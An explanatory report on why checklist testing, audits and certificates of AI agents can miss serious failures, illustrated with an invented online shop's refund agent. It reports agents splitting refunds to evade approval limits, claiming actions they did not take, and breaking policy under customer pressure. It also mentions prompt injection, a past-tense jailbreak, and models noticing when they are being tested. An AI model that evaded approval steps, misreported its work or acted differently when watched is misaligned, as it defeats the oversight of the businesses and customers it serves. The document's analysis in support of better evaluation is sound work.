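# Limits of compliance-style testing and auditing of AI agents before deployment

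## What compliance-style testing of an AI agent is

Compliance-style testing checks a system before release against a list of requirements fixed in advance. A tester gathers evidence on each requirement, and the system passes or fails each one. Organisations used this method on ordinary software long before they applied it to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. An agent can pass every requirement and still fail seriously in use. The value of a pass depends on what the list covered, what the tester tried, and who did the testing.

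### The system under test

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with software called a scaffold, which supplies its prompts, tools, memory and permissions, and sets any steps at which a person must approve an action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes agents as a heightened reliability risk because they act directly on other systems and leave people fewer chances to intervene. For example, if a chatbot misstates a refund policy, staff can still catch the error before any money moves, whereas an agent with access to the payment system may already have paid the refund.

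An invented online shop, for example, uses an agent to answer its customers. The agent reads emails and attachments, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to €200. It must get human approval for larger refunds and must never reveal one customer's data to another. It handles 200,000 conversations a month, so a mistake that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations happens about 20 times a month.

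The shop would learn little from testing the model alone. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on almost the same task, in which a support agent with a $500 limit faced a request for a $1,200 refund, 60 times in each of several set-ups. The right response was to escalate the request and pay nothing. When the refund tool had no built-in limit, the agent passed 3 of the 60 trials and paid out in 54. A set-up that divided the work among several agents passed 57. SKILDER, a system that gives the agent tools according to its role and blocks refunds above the limit in software, passed only 48, but it never paid more than $500. A buyer who compared only the pass rates would have chosen the multi-agent set-up, even though nothing in its software would have stopped a model from paying the full $1,200.

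A test result therefore applies only within its scope, which is the tested combination of model version, prompts, tools and permissions, together with the data, users, tasks and conditions of the test. If the shop switches to a newer model or lets the agent open a new kind of attachment, the old result no longer covers the shop's system.

### How a check proceeds

The procedure comes from security work. In the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for information systems, the assessment step starts with choosing an assessor or a team. The assessors write a plan, and after it is reviewed and approved, they examine the controls, which are the safeguards the system is supposed to have. A check on an AI agent works in much the same way. Someone writes down a requirement and decides what evidence would satisfy it, a tester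 collects the evidence and marks a pass or a fail, and a responsible person signs off on the list.

Checklists for agents mix questions about the agent with questions about the organisation deploying it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) offers a readiness checklist that covers whether the organisation records the agent's full sequence of actions, whether it has defined acceptance criteria, and which decisions a person must review before the agent carries them out. It also covers whether the organisation has described the failure modes of its field, meaning the distinct ways the agent can go wrong there, such as acting without the required approval. These preparations are sensible, but a company could truthfully report all of them and still have an agent that fails often.

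The shop's own list has five lines, and the refund agent passes them all.

| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunds above €200 need human approval | A tester asks for €350; the agent requests approval and pays nothing | Pass |
| 2. The agent does not reveal another customer's data | A tester asks for the delivery address on someone else's order; the agent declines | Pass |
| 3. The agent refunds only orders that belong to the sender | A tester quotes a stranger's order number; the agent pays nothing | Pass |
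| 4. The prompt tells the agent to ignore instructions inside attachments | A reviewer reads the prompt and finds the sentence | Pass |
| 5. The system logs every refund | A reviewer matches ten refunds to ten log entries | Pass |

The head of customer service signs, and the agent goes live.

### Three questions behind a pass

Evidence of this kind can help show whether a control exists, whether it works in the cases the tester tried, and whether the agent will behave acceptably in use. NIST's definition of *security control assessment* draws a similar distinction between whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Acceptable behavior in use is unusually hard to establish for an agent, because its inputs are whatever customers write.

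Line 4 checks only whether a control exists. The sentence is meant to guard against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its task, but nobody has tested the agent with an attachment containing such instructions. An agent can break a written rule under quite ordinary pressure. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a retail agent whose prompt restricted refunds to the original payment method or a gift card already on the customer's account. A scripted customer wanted the money in a PayPal account, called the policy unacceptable, threatened to complain and resisted transfer to a human. Agents built on leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the rule. With added software that checked each action against a formal version of the policy, the agent refused and escalated. Newer models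 may well follow the rule under that script, but a reviewer cannot learn this by reading the prompt.

Line 1 has better evidence, since a tester made the request and watched the agent handle it correctly. Suppose a customer wants €540 back for a damaged sofa. The approval queue is slow, the customer is impatient, and the agent issues three refunds of €180. Each payment is under the limit, the order belongs to the sender, and the log contains all three entries. Every line of the checklist still passes, but the agent has paid out €540 without the approval the policy was meant to secure.

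Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe the general pattern, in which every step passes its own check but the whole sequence breaks the policy. Their purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and no more than $250 a day, and it makes three purchases of $90, for a total of $270. A check that sees only one purchase at a time cannot detect the violation, however accurate it is. This follows logically, but Kurady and colleagues, most of whom work for a vendor, argue from constructed examples, which do not show how often such violations happen. The nearest count comes from the SKILDER trials in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. In nine of 60 cases, the agent responded to the $1,200 request with a partial refund within its $500 limit, although the workflow called for escalation and no payment.

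The shop should add a sixth line that caps the total refunded per order. That would prevent the split refund, but someone has to think of the problem first, and other failure modes are much harder to guess. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small agents queues of ten requests for three types of task, one of which was refunds. The seventh request was always one the agent should not carry out, such as a refund above the approval limit that no manager had approved. The third request was ordinary in one version of the queue. In the other version, it resembled the seventh, but someone had properly lifted the restriction, for instance by giving a manager's approval for an over-limit refund.

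When the look-alike was in the queue, the agents also carried out the forbidden request more often. Across the three task types, Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation in 192 runs to 45, and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning from 84 in 1,536 to 813. Violations rose for all 13 models, though Seed-OSS-36B went only from none to 4 in 1,536, which could be chance. Every model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the figures do not carry over to a refund agent built on a large hosted model, but the weakness in the test design does. A tester who sends one over-limit request in a fresh conversation never creates the condition that triggers the failure.

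A tester who checks only the end result can also miss visible failures in the process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated fields. It checked separately whether the final record was correct and whether the agent had followed the required process, such as giving a legally required notice. Of 840 runs, 69.3% ended with the correct record, but only 13.8% did both, so four in five apparent successes included a procedural failure. A language model did much of the grading. An expert who reviewed 120 runs confirmed about 95% of the failures the model had flagged, but the team had used those same runs to refine the grader.

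The results depended heavily on which requirements the test included. In a mode where the agent could submit cases itself, GPT-5.4 passed on both outcome and process in 0.8% of tasks. When Yu and colleagues rescored the same recordings of the agent's work without the checks on how it submitted a case, the pass rate rose to 18.3%.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes on τ-bench, a widely used test of airline and retail service agents, involved a violation, such as misstating the policy to the customer or claiming an action that the agent had not taken. Some successes happened by chance, because of how the simulated customer behaved.

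### Tests, audits and certificates

Testing, auditing and certification are different activities, though people often use "tested", "audited" and "certified" as if they were rising grades of the same thing. None of them guarantees that the agent will handle the sofa case correctly. Testing runs the agent and records what it does. An audit examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. An auditor of the shop might confirm that the tester ran all five lines on the released version and that the right person signed, without sending the agent an email. Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that stated requirements were met. It may rest on tests, on an audit of procedures or on both, and a buyer has to read the scope to find out which.

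Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, either the organisation itself or an independent third party may carry out an audit. The maker knows the system best and can test it at every stage, but also wants to release it. A paid outsider may bring specialist knowledge and new ideas for tests, but depends on the maker for fees and access. Even unpaid evaluators can have ties to the makers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026 that the non-profit evaluator METR does not take payment from AI companies, but disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations cordial.

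A government body is more independent of the maker's commercial interests, but its work may not cover the product a buyer has in mind. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a joint exercise in which several countries tested two models, acting as agents, for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and checked whether the findings held across languages. The exercise anonymised both models, so the shop can learn from it what kinds of failure to look for, but not how its own agent behaves.

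### What the International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the world. One cause is that a test may not measure the property it is said to measure, which is a problem of construct validity. For example, a model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Even a sound test may predict real use poorly. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every way a model can fail. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

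Most of these examples concern models that answer questions, so applying them to agents takes some inference. Bengio and colleagues judge that tests of agents face similar limits, and they say systematic evaluations of agent reliability are scarce and unstandardised. Certain faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. They also report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. This evaluation awareness may change how a model behaves, and the shop's tester may not be hard to spot because both the customer and the order are made up.

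Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, goes further than a fixed list of checks because testers deliberately search for inputs that make the agent fail. But Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because faults often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. The refund agent's five passes are based on three emails, one reading of a prompt and ten log entries.

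## What current standards and certificates for agents check

The online shop wrote its own five-line list and did its own checking. A company that buys an agent usually sees only a certificate or an auditor's report from the vendor, based on requirements someone else wrote and evidence the buyer may never see. To judge that document, the buyer has to find out who did the assessment, what they examined, which version of the agent they assessed, and when.

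Suppose the shop had bought its refund agent from a vendor that sent a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate. All three could be genuine and current, but only AIUC-1 requires an outsider to run the agent.

### What each scheme examines

For SOC 2, an outside auditor reports on the vendor's general controls as a service provider, under rules set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Typical controls restrict who can log in to the vendor's servers or set out how staff change its software. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers how they worked over a period. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover agent-specific risks such as prompt injection. A clean report is some evidence that the vendor looks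 after its servers and customer records, but it does not show the shop how the agent responds to a customer who wants €540 for a sofa.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the vendor's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it governs its AI work. Accredited certification bodies assess this system, and since July 2025 they have had a standard of their own. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes it as extra requirements for bodies that audit and certify these systems, meant to make their work competent and consistent. Holding certifiers accountable is a real strength, but a vendor could have an excellent procedure for reviewing its agents and still release one that splits refunds.

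| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | When | Does an outsider run the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The vendor's general controls | An audit firm the vendor chooses | On a date or over a period stated in the report | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor's AI management system | An accredited certification body | Dates stated on the certificate | No |
| AIUC-1 | Controls on a particular agent, plus technical tests | AIUC runs the tests; an auditor the vendor chooses reviews the other evidence | Yearly audit, with tests every three months | Yes |
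| EU AI Act conformity assessment | Whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | Often the provider itself | Before release and after a substantial modification | Usually not required |

The version is the easiest of these details to overlook. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. He warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate does not cover what the buyer will use. The shop's vendor might have certified a version that could look up orders but not issue refunds, in which case the certificate would not cover the only tool that pays out money.

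### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". The standard has more than 50 controls in six domains. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software-quality website, summarises the domains. Data and privacy covers keeping data confidential and intact, and security covers unauthorised access. Safety covers harmful actions, reliability covers predictable behaviour and recovery from errors, accountability covers logs and human oversight, and society covers wider social harm.

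The evidence a vendor needs varies by control, and some controls require a technical test by a third party. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a guide to the requirements, lists tests of whether an agent can be pushed into harmful outputs, including angry responses, high-risk advice, bias and deception. Third parties must repeat these tests at least every three months, and the same interval applies to tests for answers outside the agent's job. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page from a supplier of testing software, also lists adversarial robustness and third-party testing of tool calls, the requests through which a model operates other software. Tool calls matter most to the shop because the agent pays every refund through one.

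Other controls require a working feature. For example, the vendor must have an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review, and must keep logs that would support an investigation. An auditor can check such a feature without sending the agent any messages, much as the shop's reviewer matched ten refunds to ten log entries. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs. These are better evidence than a written policy. Someone who read the refund tool's configuration with the sofa case in mind would notice that nothing in it adds up several payments on one order.

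Vendors can meet a few controls with documentation alone. CompliancePoint says the society domain requires vendors to "implement or document guardrails" against misuse for cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse, so documenting them is enough. Zeltser makes the same criticism of some controls in the safety domain, saying that documentation alone can satisfy categories that depend on judgement. But the safety domain also includes the quarterly tests for harmful outputs. Because the evidence required varies within a domain, a buyer has to ask what the assessor saw for each control.

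The technical tests include many scenarios. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the notes to a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, mentions thousands of adversarial simulations. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki, the software company UiPath cited more than 2,000 risk scenarios when it announced its own certification. These totals cover many kinds of failure, so the shop would want to know how many scenarios involved a refund, and whether the customer in any of them could get the same money back in instalments.

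AIUC runs technical retests every quarter between annual audits and updates the standard quarterly. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and he tells buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest. A certificate issued in January may cover a model that the vendor has replaced by September.

### Who tests, certifies and insures

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so according to Zeltser, the vendor decides which of its products count as agents, which of those to certify, and which tools, data flows and setting the assessment covers. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. That is good practice, but a vendor that wants an easy certificate could start with its simplest agent.

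The vendor also picks its auditor, although it has only recently had a choice. A consultancy's listing on AWS recorded a single accredited auditor in February 2026, and other firms have since entered the market, including the British standards body BSI. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes its share of the work as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Zeltser is concerned that auditors compete for repeat business. Promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, and he expects the same pressure to affect how closely an AIUC-1 auditor reads the evidence.

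The split between auditing and testing limits this danger, because an auditor cannot go easy on a technical test that someone else runs. Similarly, according to the notes to Dattani's episode, AIUC-1 will not become a commodity because an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or fails them. This is a fair answer to the worry about auditors, but it does not help with scope, since the scans an agent passes may cover a version that nobody uses.

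The scheme also depends heavily on AIUC, which writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. According to Schellman, the AIUC team also helps applicants assess their initial gaps and then close them. The auditors, by contrast, may not help a client prepare, according to the AWS listing. Sensiba names the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory as outside contributors to the standard. Another technical contributor, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, has also had a product certified, according to the wiki.

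Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, which were inflated partly because companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC similarly earns more when more vendors seek certificates, and vendors are less likely to seek one that is hard to get.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives the company a reason to certify carefully, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a real difference from the rating agencies, which had no such stake in the bonds they rated.

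The founders' argument is stronger the more of each loss AIUC bears. The podcast notes link the insurance to Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers take on risk, so other firms may carry part of the cost. A certifier that insures agents also loses money only when someone makes a claim. If the refund agent overpays a few customers each month, the shop may not notice, or the sums may be too small to claim. If it gives a customer's address to a stranger, the customer may never find out. An insurer can also raise the premium for a risky agent, which covers the insurer's losses but doesn't make the agent safer. The argument is therefore convincing for large, visible losses that a policy covers, but much less so for other losses.

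### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are voluntary, though a customer may insist on them. The EU AI Act will require an assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU product law, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would probably need a conformity assessment. The shop's refund agent does not obviously fit either list, so its vendor probably would not need one.

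Even then, the provider would assess itself, because *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online version of the Act, prescribes self-assessment for every use in Annex III except biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and checks its design and development process. The documentation can include test results, but no outsider has to run the system or repeat a test.

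The provider of a biometric system may do its own assessment only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards, which are European technical standards for meeting the Act, or the European Commission's common specifications where these are available. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for such work. A product under Annex I follows the procedure in its own sector's law, which does not always involve a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

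*Article 15*, in the European Commission's version, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those from interactions with people or other systems, and it must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Prompt injection seems to fit that description, but the article does not name it. The article also does not set a maximum failure rate or a number of trials. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

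A provider must therefore decide what "appropriate" means for its own system. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, says that the Act does not clearly define these terms. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists actions that would demonstrate compliance with the article. Some are yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if the reports recorded frequent failures.

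None of this binds providers yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force that July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I.

A system already on the market by then is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep supplying units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Whether an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether switching its underlying model counts as a significant change. Once the rules cover a system, a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

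The same regulation added a rule that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The European Union also mentioned agents by name, but only in a list of codes that assessment bodies use to state which technologies they are competent to assess. "Agentic AI" comes under the last code, which is for emerging technologies that no other code covers and adds no requirements for agents to meet.

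### NIST's initiative on agent standards

The United States has begun work on standards specifically for AI agents. NIST launched the effort on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity.

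NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promised voluntary guidelines, along with security evaluations that would help consumers compare products. Those evaluations could be very useful to buyers. At its launch in February, however, the initiative's output was a request for information on agent security, with answers due by 9 March, and a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and receive authorisation, open for comment until 2 April. Listening sessions on obstacles to adoption were to begin in April. The February documents were consultations, so a vendor could not certify an agent against them. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework is guidance and, as Zeltser notes, has no direct route to certification either.

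### What vendors publish about their agents

Vendors often publish very little safety evidence that a buyer could use to supplement a thin certificate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It covered eight kinds of safety information for each agent, including guardrails, evaluations and third-party testing. Of the resulting 240 fields, 135 had no public information. Enterprise platforms had the highest share of empty fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat applications.

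Staufer and colleagues reviewed 30 agents and found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Evaluations published by other vendors mostly covered the underlying model, without the agent's tools and permissions. The review found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and documented third-party testing for only three.

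Compliance standards were much easier to find, and only five of the 30 agents had none on record. For example, HubSpot listed compliance with SOC 2 and with privacy rules for Breeze, a platform on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. It also reported that an outside firm had done penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but it published neither the method nor the results.

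Staufer and colleagues used only public information and ran no tests of their own, so an empty field in their index does not prove that a vendor did no testing. Some vendors may share results privately with customers. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The index also predates most of the growth of AIUC-1, so the situation may have improved in 2026.

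The figures on enterprise platforms matter most for the shop, because a business might well build a refund agent on such a platform. The platform's maker cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. Many platforms leave guardrails to the customer. If the shop sets the €200 limit and writes the prompt itself, the platform's certificate is unlikely to cover either.

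### The case for compliance checks

With so little published, a common list of requirements is clearly useful. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has joined the consortium behind AIUC-1, argues that organisations without a standard improvise, usually poorly. The shop's fourth line, on instructions inside attachments, is a fair example. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer-service agents, names prompt injection among the common risks of such agents, along with data leakage, unsafe tool calls and weak escalation to human staff. Reading that list might have prompted the shop to run a proper test.

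Checks are also good at finding missing controls. In the experiment with the $1,200 request, one set-up's refund tool had no built-in limit. An auditor who asked to see the limit would have found this before anyone ran a trial. Many serious failures have similarly plain causes, such as a log that nobody switched on or an approval step that exists only in a policy document. A fixed checklist works well for finding these gaps because the assessor knows in advance which controls should be there.

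An AIUC-1 assessment is fairly quick. Schellman estimates that a typical one takes about four to eight weeks, and CompliancePoint estimates five to ten for organisations that already have AI governance in place. One assessment can serve many customers, who would otherwise each have to send the vendor their own questionnaire. A small business lacks the staff and bargaining power to examine every supplier itself.

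A shared list also lets buyers compare vendors. If two vendors hold the same certificate, a buyer can ask both for the same test results and compare them. Each vendor sets the scope of its own certificate, so the buyer first has to check that the scopes match for the comparison to be fair. Figures showing that certified agents fail less often in use than others would further strengthen the case for certificates.

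Finally, a check records who is responsible for the decision. If the shop's agent later obeys an instruction hidden in an attachment, an investigator can see on line 4 that the only evidence was that someone had read the prompt, and can ask the head of customer service, who signed the list, why that was enough.

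## Why checklists drift towards what is easy to verify

The shop checked line 4 by having someone read the prompt, because that took a minute and gave a definite answer. Checklist writers make similar choices on every line, and practical constraints favour requirements that an assessor can verify quickly. A checklist can therefore miss the worst failures even when everyone involved is honest and careful.

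### How a requirement gets onto a list

Someone has to write each requirement before the test begins, so a checklist covers only failures its writers already know about or can imagine. That is why the shop's checklist did not mention split refunds.

The requirement also needs a sign that an assessor can observe. "The agent treats upset customers well" has no obvious sign, so the checklist item might become "the agent offers to transfer an upset customer to a person". That offer often goes with good service, but an agent could make it in every conversation and still treat customers badly.

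Different assessors using the same checklist should reach the same verdict, or vendors will complain that the result depends on who did the assessment. Two assessors will agree on whether a log exists, but they may well disagree on whether the agent was right to refund a loyal customer who had lost the receipt. A checklist author who wants consistent results therefore leaves out the question about the refund.

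Testers also leave out checks that take too long. A tester can send a single request and read the reply in a few minutes. Playing an impatient customer through 20 messages takes much longer, and the tester has to repeat the conversation because the agent may act differently the next time. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, few testers have time to look for it.

Documents, single replies and known faults meet all these conditions. Testing long sequences of actions and finding rare events both take a lot of resources, and good judgement is hard to score consistently. The table applies the conditions to six properties of the refund agent and includes rough ratings of the harm.

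| Property | What an assessor has to do | Ease of checking | Harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells the agent to ignore instructions in attachments | Read the prompt | Very easy | Small on its own, since the agent may resist without the sentence or obey despite it |
| The system logs every refund | Match payments to log entries | Easy | Moderate: errors go unnoticed for longer |
| The refund tool blocks any single payment above €200 without approval | Read the configuration and attempt one payment | Easy | Large: one error could cost thousands of euros |
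| The agent does not split a refund to avoid approval | Hold long conversations and add up the payments | Hard | Large: the total has no ceiling |
| The agent never reveals another customer's data | Try many wordings, languages and attachments | Hard | Very large: the shop cannot take the data back |
| The agent makes sensible exceptions to the policy | Have experienced staff judge many conversations | Hard, and staff will disagree | Moderate: unfair treatment and lost customers |

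A shop with time for only three checks might do the three easiest and so miss both split refunds and leaks of customer data. The easy check on the refund tool's limit is worth doing, but the shop would do better to rate how much harm the failure of each property would cause before asking how to check it.

### What happens once a pass brings a reward

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York City law on hiring tools, cites similar findings from education and science, and notes that the problem is worst close to a decision threshold. For example, some scientists have adjusted their analyses until a result just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

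The sentence in line 4 could lose its value in the same way. At first, only developers who have thought about prompt injection put it in their prompts, and they have probably taken other precautions too, so a buyer who finds the sentence learns something about the developer. Once large customers start to require it, careless developers add it as well, because doing so takes no effort, and buyers can no longer use it to tell careful developers from careless ones.

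A reward also changes where a vendor spends its time. If the vendor knows that the assessor will ask for a €350 refund, its engineers will make sure the agent handles that request, which leaves less time for requests that nobody will check. This happens even without cheating, because any sensible team with a deadline fixes the failures it expects an assessor to find.

A measure weakens more when it is easier to produce the sign without the property. Even if a vendor builds a €200 limit into the refund tool only to get a certificate, the tool still blocks larger payments, so the buyer is still protected.

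### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool. These tools score, rank or screen applicants. Unlike agents, they do not carry out a task over several steps, so their failure rates cannot be used to estimate those of a refund agent. The law is still a useful example because it turned the broad aim of fair hiring into a requirement that an outsider could verify, and researchers have since examined the results.

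The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, this is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

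The ratio covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. It also does not show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules do not specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

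Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024 and found that 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Missing data can change the result a great deal. Suppose 50 more people had applied in the example without stating their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's ratio would fall to 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and rise to 1.2 if it selected them all. When they applied this method to the real audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge such an extreme pattern is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure would be 28%.

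The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports relied on such data. In at least one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to produce similar rates for every group, so a biased tool could get an excellent ratio without its own scores being measured.

Auditors got inconsistent results even with an exact formula. If they compare every group with the one that has the highest rate, no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Still, the audits revealed some problems, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them.

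For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers a tool only if its output carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. Two companies could therefore use the same model and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

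The audits the students found looked good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers may also have withheld bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio. This does not contradict the earlier count, because their sample is larger and they count audits rather than individual ratios.

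In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, according to a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits itself.

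The difference between one and 17 is consistent with a drift towards what is easy to verify, because confirming that a company has posted an audit is much easier than judging whether its auditor was independent or its data sound. Poor enforcement also played a part. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, DLA Piper notes, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that, with limited resources, it mainly acted on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt write that it declined to investigate all the potential violations fully, so the number of actual violations remains unknown.

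### The allegations against Delve

In New York, the auditors' methods and the employers' choices could weaken an audit without anyone inventing evidence. In March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver made a much more serious accusation in *Delve* against a start-up that helps companies obtain documents such as SOC 2 reports, which cover a vendor's general controls.

The writer, whose employer was a Delve customer, said the platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, supplied the same ten business risks to every customer, and published a page listing each customer's security measures before the customer had done any work. According to deepdelver, Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before the auditors had reviewed anything, and the audit firms simply approved them.

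Delve denies this. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its founders, Kaushik and Kocalar, say the accusations misrepresent its policy templates, which they call standard on every compliance platform. PoweredbyAI's *Delve accused of misleading customers with ‘fake compliance’* reports that the company also said only independent, licensed auditors issue final reports, and distinguished draft templates from pre-filled evidence. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced moves to rival platforms. These moves show a loss of confidence but do not prove the accusations.

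If the accusations are true, Delve committed fraud, and an honest auditor could have uncovered it by asking a director about the board meeting. An honest SOC 2 audit has other limits. Buyers still have to check its scope and dates, as Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a lawyers' note on the affair, advises. Even genuine evidence may show very little. For example, a company could pass with accurate minutes of a board meeting at which the directors spent only two minutes on security.

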